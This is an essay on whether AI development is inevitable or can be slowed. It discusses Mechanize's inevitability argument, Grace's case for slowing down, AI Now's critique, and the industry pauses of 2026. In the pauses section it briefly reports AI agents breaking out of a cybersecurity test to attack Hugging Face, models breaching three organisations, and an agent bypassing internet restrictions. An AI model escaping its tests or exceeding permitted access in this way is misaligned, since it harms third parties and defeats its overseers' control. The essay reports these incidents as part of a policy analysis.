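In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, which he had co-founded, to start Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all work. Fortune reported that the head of a group campaigning for a pause called him a traitor. That October he and two colleagues published *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), arguing that the automation of all jobs is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten this automation or wait for others to do it.

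They add to Heilbroner's evidence. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium, and in 1937 engineers in Britain and Germany ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

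Their example of the Aztecs also supports the opposite conclusion. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on clay figurines, but for centuries nobody there used wheeled carts, probably because there were no horses or oxen to pull them. This suggests that societies adopt inventions that are worth using in their circumstances. Barnett and his co-authors would probably agree, since their argument rests on incentives as well as physics, but governments can change some incentives.

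They do address the best-known counterexamples. They say America could nearly give up building nuclear power stations because coal and gas do much the same job, and countries could forgo human cloning because any advantage from it would take decades to arrive. They predict that prevention will fail when a technology has no close substitute and gives quick, overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons do. As evidence, they note that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home in the nineteenth century, and that America gave up its attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s.

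This is a real theory because it can be tested. Nuclear weapons are their strongest case, and the record is mixed. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. Several others had the means to build them but stopped. Restraint did not prevent nuclear weapons, but it greatly limited who got them. Limiting who builds superhuman machines might help little, since one machine could be enough to replace humanity.

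Katja Grace of AI Impacts had challenged most of this three years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), which says that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people worldwide every year. Medicine, genetics and nuclear power all moved much more slowly than they could have, often because of concerns about safety or ethics.

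Both sides could be right, because they are thinking on different timescales. Penicillin did arrive, and its eleven-year delay hardly shows in a history of civilisation, but the delay mattered a great deal to patients in the 1930s. Barnett and his colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, and delay is most of what Grace is asking for. But they dismiss it as misguided because they expect automation to bring enormous wealth and longer lives. They don't mention the risk of losing control of the machines, which is the reason Grace wants more time.

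Grace also questions whether a race is worth joining. Her simplest game gives the same result as the two-player example in Vinge's case. A more detailed model, which gives a surprising result, assumes a careless rival that puts everything into speed. You can race too, with an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety research and certainly lose. An unsafe machine has a 7% chance of killing everyone and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A rival that wins with a safe machine has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity.

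In the model, a competitor does better by helping its rival than by racing if the rival can use half of its safety work. That might roughly halve both dangers, which removes about seven percentage points of risk, while making the rival certain to win adds only about two and a half. The result reverses if the rival ignores the research, so it depends on whether safety methods spread between competitors.

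Grace also argues that stopping people from building superhuman machines might not require a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because nobody wants to. If superhuman machines would probably kill whoever built them, spreading good information might be enough to stop people building them. But informed people disagree. Grace reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%, and many would accept those odds. A slowdown could also backfire if chips kept improving in the meantime, causing a sudden jump in progress when work resumed.

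Two replies to Mechanize fall between these positions. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accepts that technologies have some order but holds that people can steer which ones come first. Kulveit objects that Mechanize's essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it could improve. Mechanize ended the essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", which implies that engineers who decline the job delay it slightly.

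### Inevitability and regulation

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". People assume that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. The institute argued that this belief attracts investment and gives governments an excuse to leave existing harms alone. It points to America's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed by its own standards.

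AI Now is persuasive about who gains from the story but less convincing about the technology. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may be right, but AI has improved a lot since then. The institute also blames people who warn of extinction for making the technology look powerful and encouraging a race with China. That probably happened in some cases, such as OpenAI's founding.

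It is harder to establish whether such stories change the law. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and by a group concerned with present harms. They conclude that these accounts narrow the range of policies that seem possible. They also describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and Bareis and Katzenbach think this creates a lock-in, because governments that spend money on a promise need results.

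This shows how governments talk, but three manifestos can't show what legislators would have done without them. The comparison also fits one of its examples badly, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt, which would be pointless if nothing could stop the machines. France and Germany used the same language as the other two and still adopted the European Union's AI Act. A government that believes AI is coming may regulate it or stand aside. The belief that nobody can slow AI down leaves fewer options, and several people who had held it changed course in 2026.

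### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, made the first large request for a pause. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, including Musk, who registered xAI the same month, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

Anthropic had made its own promise to halt development if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pressure that Dafoe described had affected a company that had tried to resist it.

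In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In response, both companies held back some of their work.

| Month | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
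|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for products | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

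The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause, which came after an agent bypassed internet restrictions. Reuters reported the shelved release.

These pauses refute the idea that no company can stop, but they are a weak test of the competition argument because most were short. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind, while one that stops for six months faces rivals whose systems can handle tasks nearly three times as long. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since they didn't want to sell a product that attacks its customers. They haven't yet had to give up a system that was working well over the risk that it might become dangerous later.

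Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, eight months after he had called substantial slowing untenable. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the first step, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Anthropic had committed only to the first step, which doesn't directly slow anyone down. It launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

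The heads of three leading companies now say they want to pace development, but none has stopped competing. Each may be waiting for the others. They may also need a government's help, since American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products. Some of the pressure on them comes from staff. NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In October, recently departed employees of AI companies testified to New York's city council.

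The American government has refused to help slow AI development. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press, and promised never to stifle AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It sets no limit on what the companies build. His refusal makes a slowdown much less likely for now, but he could have chosen to support one, as several of the companies had just asked.

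Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a shared channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The dialogue gives the two countries somewhere to discuss inspections, which neither has agreed to, though it doesn't give either a reason to trust the other. They could equally use the channel to warn each other of accidents while both continue to develop AI as fast as they can.
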